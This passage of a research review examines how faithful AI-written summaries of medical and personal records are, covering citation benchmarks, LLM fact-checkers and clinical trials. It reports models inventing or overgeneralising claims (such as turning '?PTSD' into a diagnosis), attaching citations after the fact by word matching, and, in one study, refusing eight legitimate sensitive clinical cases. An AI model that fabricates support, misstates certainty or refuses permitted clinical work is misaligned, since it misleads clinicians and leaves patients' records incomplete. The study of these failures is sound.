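The faithful summary scores slightly lower than that one-line version. The entries directly state eight of its nine atomic claims. The ninth is that the record does not show whether an assessment followed the nurse's query. Entry 4 can't support this, because the nurse wrote it before any assessment could have taken place. A strict recall count therefore penalises the summary for abstaining on this point.

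A program that only tests links would pass the faulty summary, since all four labels lead to real entries. A reader who opens the entries has a better chance of finding the errors. Entry 3 doesn't contain the word "abuse", so the mismatch is fairly plain. Entry 4 does contain "PTSD", so to catch that error the reader has to notice the question mark, know what it means in clinical shorthand and realise that no diagnosis followed. Citations are thus better at exposing inventions than overgeneralisations, and a hurried reader may trust the PTSD claim more after seeing the entry.

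Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, scored fabricated citations and misread sources separately. Headache specialists reviewed research summaries written by an expert and by three models that could search the literature, and deducted a point for each flaw. Anthropic's Sonnet lost no points for fabricated citations and an average of 0.3 for fabricated content. Its overall correctness score of 9.12 out of 10 implies that it lost about 0.6 points for misinterpreting the literature, compared with 0.18 for the experts. The experts scored 9.14 overall, so Sonnet was about as accurate, but a larger share of its errors came from misreading real sources.

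### Medical answers with web sources

SourceCheckup is a large test of whether sources support medical answers. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford developed it, and *Nature Communications* published their study in 2025. The team's earlier account, Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), describes the method and first results.

The software generates medical questions from three kinds of text: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, reference articles for doctors, and questions the public posted on Reddit. A model answers each question and lists its sources. The software then splits the answer into separate statements, and GPT-4 judges whether the sources support each one. To check GPT-4's judgements, doctors reviewed hundreds of statements. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. The first round covered five models, 1,200 questions and more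 than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

GPT-4 with web search, the most advanced system, performed best, but its sources did not support up to 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. For Gemini Pro, as few as 10% of responses were fully supported. The four models without search also gave many web addresses that did not work, a problem that web search eliminated.

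The scoring was also fairly lenient, because a statement passed if any source in the same response supported it, even if the model had listed that source for something else. Someone who opened only the source beside a statement might find support less often than these figures suggest.

Some of the failures were overgeneralisations. One GPT-4 answer included a recommended starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator, but its source covered only a newer type that works at lower energies. Another included the claim that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, but the cited source had concluded the opposite. Both sources were real and on the right subject, so checking only their titles would not have exposed the errors.

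Answers to the Reddit questions did worst, with only 30% fully supported by their citations even when the model had web search. The Stanford team notes that such questions may lack a clear answer and may draw on several areas of medicine. Personal histories often share these features, but the comparison is loose because SourceCheckup tested general medical knowledge. The models in this round are also nearly three years old, and current ones probably do better.

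### Answers cited to a patient's own notes

The ArchEHR-QA competitions come closer to citing a personal file. Research teams run their systems on the same patient questions, and the systems must base each answer on numbered sentences from hospital notes. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the first round, which 29 teams entered. The organisers paired real questions from public health forums with matching excerpts from American hospital records, and annotators labelled each sentence as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Teams had 20 cases for development and 100 for the test.

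One patient had asked whether a procedure to clear his bile duct was the only cure, or whether medication could have flushed out the sludge. A sample system answer printed by the organisers states that medication such as Zosyn, an antibiotic, "was not sufficient to flush out the sludge and stones on its own", and cites sentence 3. That sentence reports pus in the bile duct and recommends at least another week of Zosyn, but does not mention whether the drug could clear sludge. The system attached a real sentence about a medicine to an unsupported conclusion, much as the faulty summary attached "?PTSD" to a diagnosis. The clinician who answered the same question described what the procedures had done and made no such claim about medication.

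Under the strict scoring rule, precision is the share of cited sentences that annotators labelled essential, and recall is the share of essential sentences that the answer cites. The sample answer cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8, and the essential ones are 1, 5, 6 and 7, so precision and recall are both 50%. Unlike the claim-by-claim measures above, this score pools all the citations in an answer. The sample answer therefore gets credit for citing sentence 1, even though it does so to support the claim that medication alone is inadequate, which isn't in that sentence.

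Teams compete on F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and falls sharply if either is low. In 2026, the organisers divided the work into tasks that included choosing the evidence, writing the answer and matching a finished answer to its sources. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that the enlarged dataset has 167 cases. The 2026 results below come from the leaderboards in Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*.

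| Task | System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: write an answer with citations | Organisers' simple baseline | 65.3% | 32.8% | 43.7% |
| 2025: write an answer with citations | Best team | 49.6% | 72.0% | 58.8% |
| 2026: choose the essential sentences | Best team | 60.2% | 67.6% | 63.7% |
| 2026: match a clinician's answer to its sources | Best team | 88.0% | 75.9% | 81.5% |

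Many of the best 2025 system's citations were to supplementary sentences, so its low precision does not mean that half of its claims were false. Accepting those citations raises its precision to 72.9%, but more than a quarter of all its citations still point to sentences that annotators considered irrelevant.

Which sentences an answer needs is also partly a matter of opinion. After the 2025 competition, the organisers finished reconciling the annotators' labels and scored the same answers again. The F1 of ArgHiTZ, the highest-scoring team under the preliminary labels, fell from 60.5% to 50.1%. The organisers regard direct human assessment of the answers as the best standard, but they had not yet carried it out.

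Systems scored much higher when matching finished answers to sources, partly because clinicians had written the answers. The systems had to find evidence for sentences that were mostly sound. They did not have to recognise a fluent claim that the notes fail to support, which is harder and matters more in a summary of someone's life. Even with good answers, the best system missed about a quarter of the links that annotators had made.

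In the 2026 writing task, organisers judged answers mainly by their similarity to clinicians' answers, and the best team scored 36.3 out of 100. An answer could score low because it was worded differently, so the scores are little help in judging whether the citations support the claims.

Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, show that correct formatting does not ensure correct evidence. Their system, which used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, returned any answer with a faulty format to the model for correction. Every answer met the format rules within five attempts, and none of the errors on the test cases involved citation format. However, only 59.3% of the sentences the system selected as evidence were essential, or 74.3% counting supplementary ones.

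The model also refused to answer in eight cases, all involving sensitive clinical content, and correction prompts did not help. This problem is likely to be more common with sensitive histories, where descriptions of abuse or self-harm might trigger the same refusals. A system that skipped the refused passages could leave out the most serious part of the record.

Arvan and colleagues matched answers with sources by running GPT-5.2 five times and keeping each citation that enough runs agreed on. Lowering the requirement from four runs to three raised recall by 4.2 percentage points and reduced precision by 2.4 points on the development cases. The better setting depends on the use, because readers who find no citation have to search the file, while readers given a wrong one may think they don't need to.

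### Citations the model did not use

A model can cite a passage that supports its claim without having used that passage to write the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. (This is separate from a summary's faithfulness to its record.) For example, a model might write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cite a retrieved passage that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model added it afterwards as a justification, which they call *post-rationalisation*. Methods that add citations in a separate step do this by design.

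Their experiment tested Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions came from a public collection of real queries, and the evidence came from Wikipedia. The researchers recorded the model's answers, then took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended each to a different passage, where it had no factual context. They then asked the questions again and counted how often the model cited the altered passage for that phrase.

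| Passage to which the researchers added the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Passage the model had rated relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These shares cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer. The results are good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that it had answered from memory, because it could have taken the answer from a genuine source and then added the altered passage as a second citation. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to examine the model's internal states to confirm their interpretation, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) has begun to study how models generate citations.

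The 57% figure describes how one model responded to planted phrases. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports it more broadly than the experiment supports, as the share of citations in RAG output that models add after answering from memory.

A reader who wants to know whether a statement is true to the record only needs the citation to be correct. If entry 1 describes low mood after a bereavement, it supports the claim, however the model arrived at that claim. The model is also less likely to answer from memory when it summarises a private file, because it has usually not seen the person's history in training. It could still infer "PTSD" from patterns in its training data about similar people, and then find an entry to cite by matching words alone.

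How a model arrives at its citations matters more when several entries bear on the same claim. A model that starts with "heavy drinker" and then looks for support will cite the partner's remark, and it may pass over later notes that the woman rarely drank. The account can then be one-sided even though its citation is correct, and a reader who opens the citation will have no reason to look for the other notes.

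If the woman has entry 2 amended, her clinic needs to know which statements in existing summaries depended on it. A list of supporting passages may omit some that shaped the text. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) tries to identify the sources that contributed to a text by reconstructing the steps that could have produced it, though steps reconstructed afterwards may not match what the model did.

Wallat and colleagues suggest a more direct test. If the relevant information in a cited passage changes, the model should either write something different or rely on other evidence. A developer could delete entry 4 and generate the summary several times. If "PTSD" kept appearing, the term could not have come from the nurse's query alone.

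### Claims that no single passage can support

Citation systems work best when a single sentence in the record states the claim. But summaries of personal histories also make claims about what is absent, what has changed and what several notes show together.

"No history of self-harm" is a common example of the first kind. One passage that states a positive claim is enough to support it, but a record supports "not recorded" only if no passage mentions the subject, which a citation to a single passage cannot show. "No history of self-harm" can also mean three different things.

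| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "In 2021 she said she had never self-harmed" | One entry that records her answer |
| "The file contains no mention of self-harm" | A search of every entry |
| "She has never self-harmed" | More than a file can provide, although repeated direct questions would make it more likely |

For the invented woman, only the statement about the file is justified, because none of her four entries mentions self-harm or shows that anyone asked about it. A citation for that statement would have to describe the search instead of a passage: which documents the software covered, up to what date, and whether it read them in full or retrieved only a selection.

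A claim about a trend needs at least two passages and a comparison between them. If one note records a weight of 70 kg in March and another records 61 kg in June, together they support "lost 9 kg", but neither does alone. A judge who assessed each citation separately would reject both and give a supported statement a precision of zero. Assessing the citations together avoids this, and a citation can then count as useful if the claim would be unsupported without it. Majeedi and colleagues use a similar check to verify citations, and Arvan and colleagues use one to decide which sentences are essential.

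That check fails when staff have copied text. If the triage remark appears in seven notes, removing any one leaves six, so none would count as necessary. But citing all seven would make "repeated reports of heavy drinking" look well supported. A citation system for care records would need to detect copies and lead the reader to the original.

Two dated entries don't always show a trend. A summary could cite entries 1 and 4 of the invented record for the claim "Her mental health has worsened since 2014", but those entries record a resolved low mood and an unconfirmed suspicion of PTSD, which aren't measures of the same thing.

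The competition systems mostly avoid conclusions that no single source sentence states. Arvan and colleagues list citing sources for such conclusions as a common error, and their prompt told the model to cite only sentences that directly state the fact. The last check in Majeedi and colleagues' system tests whether a link is direct rather than inferred. These rules suit a task that rewards matching the annotators' links. In a summary of someone's life, they would leave conclusions drawn from several notes uncited, and readers would find those claims the hardest to trace on their own.

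A summary can often avoid the problem by stating what each entry records and leaving the conclusion to the reader. "Low mood in 2014, resolved in two months (entry 1); PTSD queried in 2023 (entry 4)" is slightly longer than "worsening mental health", but each part has a supporting passage. When a conclusion is necessary, the summary can mark it as an inference and cite all the entries it draws on.

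### Whether asking for citations reduces errors

A model required to cite sources might look for a supporting passage first and drop the claim if it finds none. It might equally make the same claim anyway and cite the closest passage available. Finding out which happens requires testing the same model on the same task with and without the citation requirement.

*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 200 abstracts of cancer trials. The models had to decide whether each trial accepted patients with localised cancer, cancer that had spread, or both, and they could abstain if the abstract did not contain enough information. In one condition they gave only the answer. In the other they also had to copy a supporting quotation word for word. The researchers ran each condition three times.

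| Model | Answered without a quotation | Answered with a quotation | Effect on accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 84.3% | Slight gain |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 92.8% | Slight gain |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 94.5% | Decrease |

The requirement made the models abstain a little more often, though some of Gemini's lost answers were invalid output. It did not reliably make the remaining answers more accurate. Depending on the model, 83.3–91.2% of runs produced a quotation that appeared in the abstract, but an LLM judge found that the quotation supported the answer in only 48.0–78.8% of the cases that had one. Some of these failures may be like the claims about absence above, since an abstract can imply which patients a trial accepted without stating it in any single sentence.

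The quotations were more useful as a filter. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the answers that the judge considered supported, accuracy rose, but fewer answers remained. A summariser could likewise delete every claim whose citation does not support it. That would remove "childhood abuse" from the faulty summary, but unless the software replaced it with an accurate claim, the summary might no longer mention the difficult childhood at all.

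*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* concludes from earlier research that prompting does not produce reliable citations without suitable training. One method that trained models to check their own claims and search again for missing evidence raised citation recall by 16–37 percentage points compared with prompting. Higher recall can come from better citations or fewer unsupported claims, so the gain doesn't establish that the models invented less.

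No one appears to have published a comparable experiment on summaries of patients' records, therapy notes or social work files. It would need to run the same model on the same files with and without an instruction to cite, and have reviewers count unsupported claims and omissions in both sets of summaries without seeing the citations. Reviewers would also need to count overgeneralisations separately, because a requirement to cite might lead a model to drop "childhood abuse", which has no matching words in the file, but would be unlikely to make it drop "PTSD".

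## Automatic checking of a summary against the record

Citations help only if somebody checks them. Software can do part of this checking by comparing each claim in a summary with the record and flagging those it cannot match. A professional can then review the flagged claims, or a model can rewrite them. Most of these checkers rely on an LLM judge, which can misread a record just as the summarising model can.

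### How a checker works

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built VeriFact, one of the best-documented checkers, at Stanford. It works in five steps.

1. An LLM rewrites the summary as atomic claims.
2. The LLM does the same with every note in the record. The software stores the resulting statements, called facts, with the type and date of the note they came from.
3. For each claim, a search by wording and meaning selects up to 50 facts.
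4. An LLM judge compares the claim with those facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason. "Not supported" covers both contradiction and partial support.
5. The software turns the labels into a score sheet, which a developer can use to accept the summary or send it back for revision.

One AI-written summary in the study described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact passed 27 of the summary's 30 claims. It labelled a claim that he had been vomiting "not addressed". It rejected a claim that doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes recorded that he was intubated for a procedure. A busy reader might have accepted the false reason because it was medically plausible.

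### What splitting can lose

If the splitting step drops a claim, nothing checks it. If it drops a qualifier, the judge checks a different claim from the one in the summary. For example, "Her partner said that she drinks a lot" might become "She drinks a lot", and the judge might then reject a carefully attributed sentence. Dropping the qualifier from the record is worse, because the partner's remark is then treated as a fact that can support "history of alcohol misuse" in the summary.

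VeriFact's prompt tells the LLM to keep the full context of each claim, but also to take the text at face value. Chung and colleagues count questions, instructions and fragments as invalid statements because they cannot be true or false. By this standard, 19.8% of the sentences in doctors' own summaries were invalid, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. After the LLM rewrote the summaries as atomic claims, only 0.4% were invalid. This makes the text easier to check, but an LLM could rewrite "?PTSD, refer", a question followed by an instruction, as either "A nurse suspected PTSD" or "The patient has PTSD", and both would count as valid.

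The table applies VeriFact's labels by hand to the faulty summary of the invented record.

| Claim | Correct label | How the checker could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood after a bereavement in 2014 | Supported | It would not notice that the summary leaves out the recovery |
| History of alcohol misuse | Not supported | It could pass the claim if the stored fact is "She drinks a lot" |
| Childhood abuse | Not addressed | It could treat "difficult childhood" as evidence of abuse |
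| PTSD | Not supported | It could pass the claim if the stored fact is "The patient has PTSD" |

Splitting can also create false claims. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. From this, the LLM produced the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show.

Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, studied the splitting step separately by having four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three American hospital systems into facts. In discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B produced 0.60. When experts reviewed 20 notes, they judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, compared with 45% of Llama's. But they found that only one of 20 sets of facts covered everything in its note. Some sets from long notes contained more than 200 facts and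 still left information out.

These differences also change error rates per claim. One error is a rate of 10% if a model splits the summary into 10 claims, but 3.8% if it splits the same summary into 26. Current checkers may lose less, because the models date from 2024 and clinical notes are harder to split than the fluent prose of an AI summary, although VeriFact has to split the notes as well as the summary.

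### VeriFact compared with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 patients at a Boston hospital. For each patient, they used two accounts of the hospital stay, one from the doctor's discharge summary and one that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes. Three clinicians, from a group of 25, labelled each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total. The majority label became the reference answer, and other clinicians settled cases where all three differed. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final version of the dataset, with 13,070 statements, as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*.

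The study's abstract compares VeriFact's best agreement with the reference answer, 92.7%, to the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%. It suggests that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. However, the 92.7% is for whole sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims.

| Agreement on AI-written summaries | Whole sentences | Atomic claims |
|---|---|---|
| Between clinicians | 84.7% | 88.5% |
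| Between VeriFact and the reference answer | 92.7% | 88.8% |

Even within a column, the comparison favours VeriFact. A mistake by either of two clinicians lowers their agreement with each other, whereas voting has already removed many mistakes from the reference answer. Suppose that each clinician chooses the right label with probability p, that their mistakes are independent, and that the two wrong labels are equally likely. Two clinicians then agree with probability

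> p² + (1 − p)²/2

Agreement of 88.5% implies that each clinician is right about 94% of the time, and 84.7% implies about 92%. On this rough estimate, VeriFact matched the average clinician on sentences and did worse on atomic claims. The 92.7% was also the best result from 72 configurations that the researchers compared on the same statements. In that configuration, retrieving five facts instead of 50 cut agreement to 72.8%, so the checker depends heavily on its search.

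Agreement can be high simply because errors are rare, as with the reviewers in San Francisco. If 95 of 100 claims are supported, a checker that approves all 100 scores 95% without catching any of the five errors. It is more useful to measure the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags and the share of its flags that are correct.

Clinicians often disagreed about unsupported claims. In the AI-written summaries, when at least one of the three clinicians marked an atomic claim "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. A two-to-one split gives 33% pairwise agreement, so the three seldom rejected a claim unanimously. Agreement is low partly because a single "not supported" vote put a claim in this group. Still, the reference answer is least certain for the claims that a checker most needs to catch.

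VeriFact also tended to label claims "not supported" where clinicians labelled them "not addressed". In a personal history, this would blur the difference between an overgeneralisation and an invention. Merging the two labels avoids the problem, but even then VeriFact's labels matched the reference answer on only 79.2% of atomic claims from doctors' own summaries. Doctors had included things they knew from elsewhere. Chung and colleagues warn that the checker may therefore do worse after a clinician has edited an AI draft.

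### How often the judge's flags were right

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues at Duke University, describes a tool that searches patients' records and writes answers with citations. The tool saved clinicians time in the trial. A modified version of VeriFact, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, checked 70 of the tool's outputs and flagged 51 claims, 27 as hallucinations and 24 as contradicting the record. The researchers checked these flags by hand.

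The researchers then checked every claim in five of the outputs. The judge had flagged 17 of 187 claims, but the record supported 11 of those 17. The check lowered the error rate from 9.1% (17/187) to 3.2% (6/187). Two of the remaining six claims were true but lacked a proper citation. Without those two, the error rate would be 2.1%.

In several of the false alarms, the judge missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited. In others, it marked a fair rewording as inaccurate or flagged an omission that was irrelevant to the question. The real errors, which the judge also flagged, included outdated information that later notes contradicted and symptoms listed in the wrong category. All of them had some related content in the record, so they were closer to overgeneralisations than to pure inventions.

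Applying the same correction to other results would be a mistake. The correction is imprecise even for Scout's 51 flags. Multiplying by 6/17 gives about 18 real errors, but with a sample of only 17, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 31. The five outputs were also unusual because they made up 7% of all outputs but contained a third of the flags. A different model, prompt or type of record could also change the share of false alarms.

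If a judge misses errors, the true error rate could be higher than the share of claims it flags. The Duke judge missed none in this sample, since all 170 claims it passed were supported. But the sample contained only six errors, and a judge that catches just 60% of errors would catch all six about one time in twenty. GPT-4o was more lenient when Munnangi and colleagues compared its verdicts with clinicians' on 1,036 pairs of texts. Its precision was 0.86, so clinicians rejected about one in seven of the pairs it accepted as supported.

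If two thirds of flags are false alarms, staff may stop taking flags seriously. Software that automatically deletes every flagged claim will also remove true statements about the person.

### Revising summaries and training the model that writes them

Two 2026 projects used checkers to correct summaries. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, a detector marked suspect passages in patient summaries that Llama 3.1 8B had written from accounts of hospital stays. The model revised those passages and the detector checked the new version. This process repeated until the detector found nothing or the process reached a set limit.

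The researchers also used the drafts and revisions as training data, pairing each original summary with a revised version that had fewer detected hallucinations. Their training method, direct preference optimisation, makes a model more likely to produce the preferred version and less likely to produce the other. After this training, the model could write a summary in one attempt without a checker. Nobody had to label the pairs by hand, but any mistakes the detector made carried over into the training data.

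Clinicians who did not know which system had produced each summary counted the hallucinations.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucinations | Of these, contradictions of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 29 | 8 |
| Revised without a detector | 31 | 2 |
| Revised with the better of two detectors | 22 | 5 |
| After training on the pairs | 15 | 8 |

The model did not reduce its total number of hallucinations when it reviewed its own work without a detector. The fall from 29 to 22 with a detector could easily be due to chance, but the fall to 15 is harder to explain that way. The clinicians' average relevance rating also rose after training, from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so the model probably did not reduce errors just by leaving out important content.

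The number of contradictions did not fall after training, and they made up more than half of the remaining errors. A contradiction may be the worst kind of error in a personal history, for example if the woman denied heavy drinking and the summary records that she admitted it. In two smaller models, each checked by one clinician, hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B.

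Piya and Beheshti's AgenticSum corrects summaries without further training. It first shortens the record to the sentences that score highest for importance, and a model drafts a summary from them. A detector then checks each sentence of the draft in two ways. An LLM judges whether the record explicitly supports the sentence, and the software measures how much of the model's attention was on the record when it wrote the sentence. Attention is a set of internal weights that govern how much each earlier token influences the next one. If either check fails, the model rewrites the sentence. The checks and rewrites repeat until the attention score settles, no new problems appear or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

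Piya and Beheshti tested AgenticSum on hospital notes and on doctor–patient conversations. An LLM judge rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). Compared with Llama 3.2 3B alone, AgenticSum lowered the average rating from 2.11 to 1.88 for the hospital notes and from 2.20 to 2.08 for the conversations. These gains are small, and an earlier system by the same researchers scored higher than AgenticSum for factual consistency on both datasets.

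People saw a much bigger improvement. Twenty-three volunteers, at most eight of them with medical degrees, compared drafts with corrected versions for three notes, one of them psychiatric. Their average severity rating for the psychiatric summary fell from 3.74 for the draft to 1.91 for the corrected version. But 23 people's ratings of three notes are weak evidence of how the system performs on other records, and the researchers used drafts that already contained hallucinations.

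In another psychiatric example from the paper, the correction missed the most important problem. The note describes a man with major depression who had suicidal thoughts and a plan the night before, though he no longer had active suicidal thoughts. The draft invented a history of car accidents and did not mention suicide. AgenticSum removed the car accidents, and the summary's hallucination score improved from 4.2 to 1.8, but the corrected version still did not mention suicide.

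A checker that starts from the claims in a summary can't find what the summary leaves out. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes the reverse check, in which clinicians list the key facts for each hospital patient and a panel of LLMs checks whether the summary includes them. The panel's agreement with the majority view of seven physicians was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A single expert scored 0.67. This method could have caught the missing suicide plan, but only if a clinician had read the note and listed the plan as a key fact. It therefore suits testing a product on sample records better than checking every summary in daily use.

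### Hearsay, doubt and dates

AgenticSum's detector can catch summaries that leave out uncertainty in the record. In one example, a brain scan raised the possibility of a benign tumour. The note included "question neurogenic tumor", and laboratory results were still pending, but the summary stated that the patient had a benign neurogenic tumour. The detector flagged this as inflated certainty. The case is similar to "?PTSD", though one example does not establish how often the detector succeeds. In the same output, the detector wrongly reported that the note did not give the patient's sex, although the note uses "he".

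The detector's prompt forbids any inference from the record. That should help it catch "PTSD", but it may also flag fair paraphrases, as the literal rule did in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. VeriFact allows more inference. A sample answer in its prompt accepts "severe cardiac disease" based on a single measurement of heart function.

VeriFact gave inconsistent verdicts on a claim that a patient's confusion was caused by taking a sleeping pill instead of his methadone. The notes mostly attributed the confusion to an infection, though one mentioned that his pain medication might have complicated matters. The judge rejected the claim when the software listed seven facts by relevance, but accepted it when the same facts were listed by date. It accepted the claim because a nurse had recorded that he took the pill, although the nurse had not written that the pill caused anything. A similar judge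 might accept an unfounded link between the invented woman's bereavement and PTSD.

Hearsay is difficult for VeriFact because the system stores the type of note with each fact but has no separate field for who made a remark. The partner's comment about the woman's drinking would be labelled as a nursing note. The judge's prompt also includes an instruction to treat the record as true. If the splitting step has removed the words "partner says", the judge has no information showing that the nurse was reporting someone else's opinion.

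VeriFact removes facts with identical wording, so seven exact copies of the partner's remark would count only once, but reworded copies would remain. The judge may also treat an old note as true even after its error has been corrected. Dates on the facts could help, but putting the facts in date order made no consistent difference across the whole test.

The other project's detectors check for unsupported times, but its list of error types has no category for summaries that drop the source's doubt or omit who said something. One detector compares medical terms in the summary with those in the source, so it might pass "PTSD" because the term appears in both.

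None of these projects tested its checker on social work files or asylum interviews. VeriFact's records came mainly from intensive care, radiology and cardiology, with no outpatient notes. Psychiatry was one of seven specialties in the Duke trial, but the published totals for the judge combine all seven. The best evidence from psychiatry is AgenticSum's survey on a single note.

A checker for personal histories could store the speaker, date and degree of certainty with every fact, and show the judge the original entry as well as the rewritten version. To test it, researchers could change one detail at a time in accurate summaries, for instance by removing "her partner said", deleting a question mark or changing "had" to "has". They could measure how many of each kind of change the checker catches, and how often it flags unaltered sentences.

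## Clinical trials and monitored hospital use

A professional still decides what goes on file, even when software can flag doubtful claims and citations can lead to their sources. Researchers have studied clinicians making these decisions in randomised trials and on hospital wards. Some measured how much time the tools save, and a few checked whether anyone removed errors before signing. None of the trials took place in a social work department or an asylum office.

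### A randomised trial of a tool that cites its sources

When Duke University's Scout cites a note for a claim, it also shows the relevant passage in an "evidence card". Gao and colleagues tested Scout in a crossover trial. Seven senior physicians from different specialties each wrote a realistic task and chose ten patients whose charts they knew. Twenty participants, including doctors, nurses and transplant coordinators, then each completed one of these tasks for ten patients who were new to them, making 200 cases in all. They used Scout for five patients and the record alone for the other five, in random order. The physician who had chosen the charts graded the results from 0 to 10 without knowing who had produced them or whether Scout was used.

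| Outcome | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Overall workload (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Mental demand (0–100, lower is better) | 37.6 | 21.0 |
| Frustration (0–100, lower is better) | 31.3 | 28.0 (could be chance) |
| Participants' rating of their own performance (0–100, lower is better) | 20.1 | 24.9 |

Tasks took 37.6% less time with Scout, and completeness scores rose by 0.84 points. Measured accuracy rose by 0.20 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.20 to a gain of 0.61. Accuracy was therefore *non-inferior*, meaning that an average loss of more than half a point was very unlikely.

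Rare, serious errors barely change an average score. If an invented diagnosis lowered one summary in 100 from 9 points to 3, the average would fall by only 0.06. More than eight of the 100 summaries would need such an error to lower the average by half a point. The trial is therefore good evidence that typical work did not get worse, but weaker evidence about rare errors that could seriously harm someone.

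The trial also can't show what the citations contributed, because it compared Scout with the record alone. Scout also searches the record, selects passages and drafts the answer, and any of these could explain the time saved. The search is the most likely reason for the gain in completeness. The citations may have slowed people down by giving them something to check. To measure the citations' effect, Duke would need a third group using Scout with the citations switched off. The participants also had instructions to verify their work, and a doctor on a busy ward might not do so.

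Although the graders found no loss of quality, participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident about facts they have found themselves, and that the brief training left participants unsure how to verify the output. Some self-doubt may be useful if it leads people to check. The result is mild evidence against the worry that cited answers make users overconfident, but it isn't conclusive because the study had no uncited version for comparison.

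Only two physicians took part in the psychiatry task, so they used Scout for ten cases in total. Gao and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about any single specialty from such small numbers.

### Errors that doctors correct and errors they leave in

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that followed particular errors from the draft to the final record. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Staff prepared their discharge papers from either standard templates or drafts by a freely available model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them in the AI group. Families in both groups understood their discharge information equally well, and reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final records for physicians.

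Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They were much better at removing unsupported additions than at correcting abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly.

| Type of error | In the drafts | Corrected | Left in the final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Wrong expansions and unsupported additions were equally common before the review, but afterwards there were four times as many wrong expansions. Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for several errors coming from the same draft.

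Yesil's explanation is that doctors easily spot a claim with no basis in the chart but skim past a plausible misreading of shorthand. A doctor who has just treated the child may well remember that an invented event did not happen. A wrongly expanded abbreviation comes from a real entry and reads like ordinary medical prose, and the summary no longer shows the abbreviation that would expose the mistake. To find the error, the doctor has to go back to the note and work out what its author meant.

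Another, more reassuring possibility is that doctors noticed some wrong expansions and left them in because a colleague would understand the meaning from context. The counts do not distinguish between these explanations, and the trial did not test why doctors missed errors.

In psychiatric notes, the same mistake could change how everyone sees a person. Some clinicians write "BPD" for borderline personality disorder and others for bipolar disorder. A summary that chose the wrong one would give the patient a serious diagnosis that nobody had made, and the entry would look normal. Changing the invented woman's "?PTSD" to "post-traumatic stress disorder" creates a similar problem, because the letters are expanded correctly and only the question mark is lost. If reviewers treat such changes as the doctors in this trial treated abbreviations, overgeneralisations will survive review more often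 than inventions. This is a reasonable inference, but the researchers did not count lost question marks.

The trial also shows why a hospital shouldn't measure safety by the amount of editing. Doctors changed 83% of the drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors in the table remained.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports on a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, where physicians were asked to revise summaries of 100 hospital stays. They changed 31.5% of the text in AI versions and 44.8% in physicians' versions, which the paper presents as a sign that the AI versions were better. However, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. Light editing can mean that a draft is good, but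 it can also result from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's polished output and overlook its mistakes. Both may have played a part at NYU. The study's time limits could also have affected how carefully people edited.

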